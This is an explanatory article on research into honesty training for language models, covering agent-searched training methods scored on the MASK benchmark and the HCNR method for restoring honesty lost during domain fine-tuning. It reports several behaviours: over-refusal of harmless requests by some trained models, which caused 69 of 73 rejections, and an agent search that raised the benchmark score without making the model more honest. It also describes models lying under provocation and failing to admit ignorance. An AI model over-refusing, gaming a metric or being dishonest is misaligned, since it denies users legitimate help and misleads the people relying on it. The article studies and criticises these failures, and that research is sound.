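The 82% comes from three parts of MASK, the benchmark the agents were optimizing for. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke dishonesty, the model improved from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), about 28% of the possible improvement. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings did just as well (5.4), so the last part of the search improved the benchmark score without making the model measurably more honest in conversation.

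The methods lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, on all ten problems. On five of them, including the first two in the table, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. MMLU scores held up on eight problems and GSM8K scores on seven. These results don't support Anthropic's summary of the work, which describes the methods as effective "without degrading capabilities". The agents could submit any method unless its 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests was entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose about 11 to 13 points and still pass.

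None of these losses was statistically significant by itself. But all ten scores fell, which would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand if training had no effect on following instructions and the results were independent. Some of the runs started from the same model, so the evidence is weaker than that, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. The formatting examples in the Gemma recipe were meant to prevent exactly this kind of loss, but they didn't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

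Two further experiments used larger models and addressed ten problems at once. On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap on the combined score, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best method they accepted closed 21.6%, so without the over-refusal check the agents would have seemed more than twice as successful. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

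In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the combined score doesn't show how much of the gain was in honesty.

### When later training removes honesty

Forgetting can also affect honesty. A company may fine-tune an honest model on medical or legal questions that all have answers. Shi and colleagues found that such training weakens a model's tendency to admit ignorance more than its ability to recognise it, and that brief retraining restores much of the lost honesty.

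Shi and colleagues retrained a model on "I don't know" datasets of several sizes and found that larger datasets made it more honest but less accurate on the questions it had been fine-tuned to answer. Preference training on similar data had the same problem.

Their alternative, honesty-critical neurons restoration (HCNR), returns some of the weights to their values before the domain training:

1. Using 128 honesty examples and 128 domain examples, measure how sensitive each loss is to each neuron, based on the squared gradients.
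2. In each layer, select the half of the neurons that matter most for honesty relative to the domain task.
3. Keep only the selections in the 40% of layers where these neurons changed most, which leaves 20% of the weights.
4. Restore those weights, then adjust them so that they work with the remaining weights, which keep their new values.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on HotpotQA. F1 and the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions are averages over five question sets.

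| Method | Examples | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.65% |
| "I don't know" data mixed into the HotpotQA training | a small share | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.15% |
| Retraining on "I don't know" data | 5,000 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.05% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 5,000 | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.00% |
| HCNR | 256 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.30% |

HCNR had the best average on both honesty measures and lost only 0.35 points of accuracy. The refusal gap matters more here than F1, which is nearly the same for the last three methods. Mixing "I don't know" examples into the domain training raised F1 but nearly eliminated the gap, so the model had learned to refuse almost regardless of the question. Developers who mix in such examples should check the gap before trusting a higher F1.

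Shi and colleagues report that HCNR recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but readers can't check this figure against the main results, which omit the original model's scores. The method didn't help on questions with false premises, where the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 points to 17.6. The researchers measured capability only on the domain task, so the effect on other abilities is unknown.

It's also unclear how much the choice of neurons matters. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons and kept the adjustment in step 4, the average gap still rose to 36.3 points, nearly halfway from 31.1 to 42.6. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving the model back towards its earlier weights. The simplest way to do that is to weaken the whole domain adapter, which they didn't include in their comparison. On a model of this size, HCNR took 3.9 minutes and retraining took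 8.8, so speed is a minor reason to choose HCNR.

The honesty in these experiments came from the original developer's extensive training. Honesty learned from a thousand examples may be easier to lose, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anyone who fine-tunes an honesty-trained model should repeat the honesty tests afterwards and keep the earlier weights, because HCNR and similar repair methods require them.
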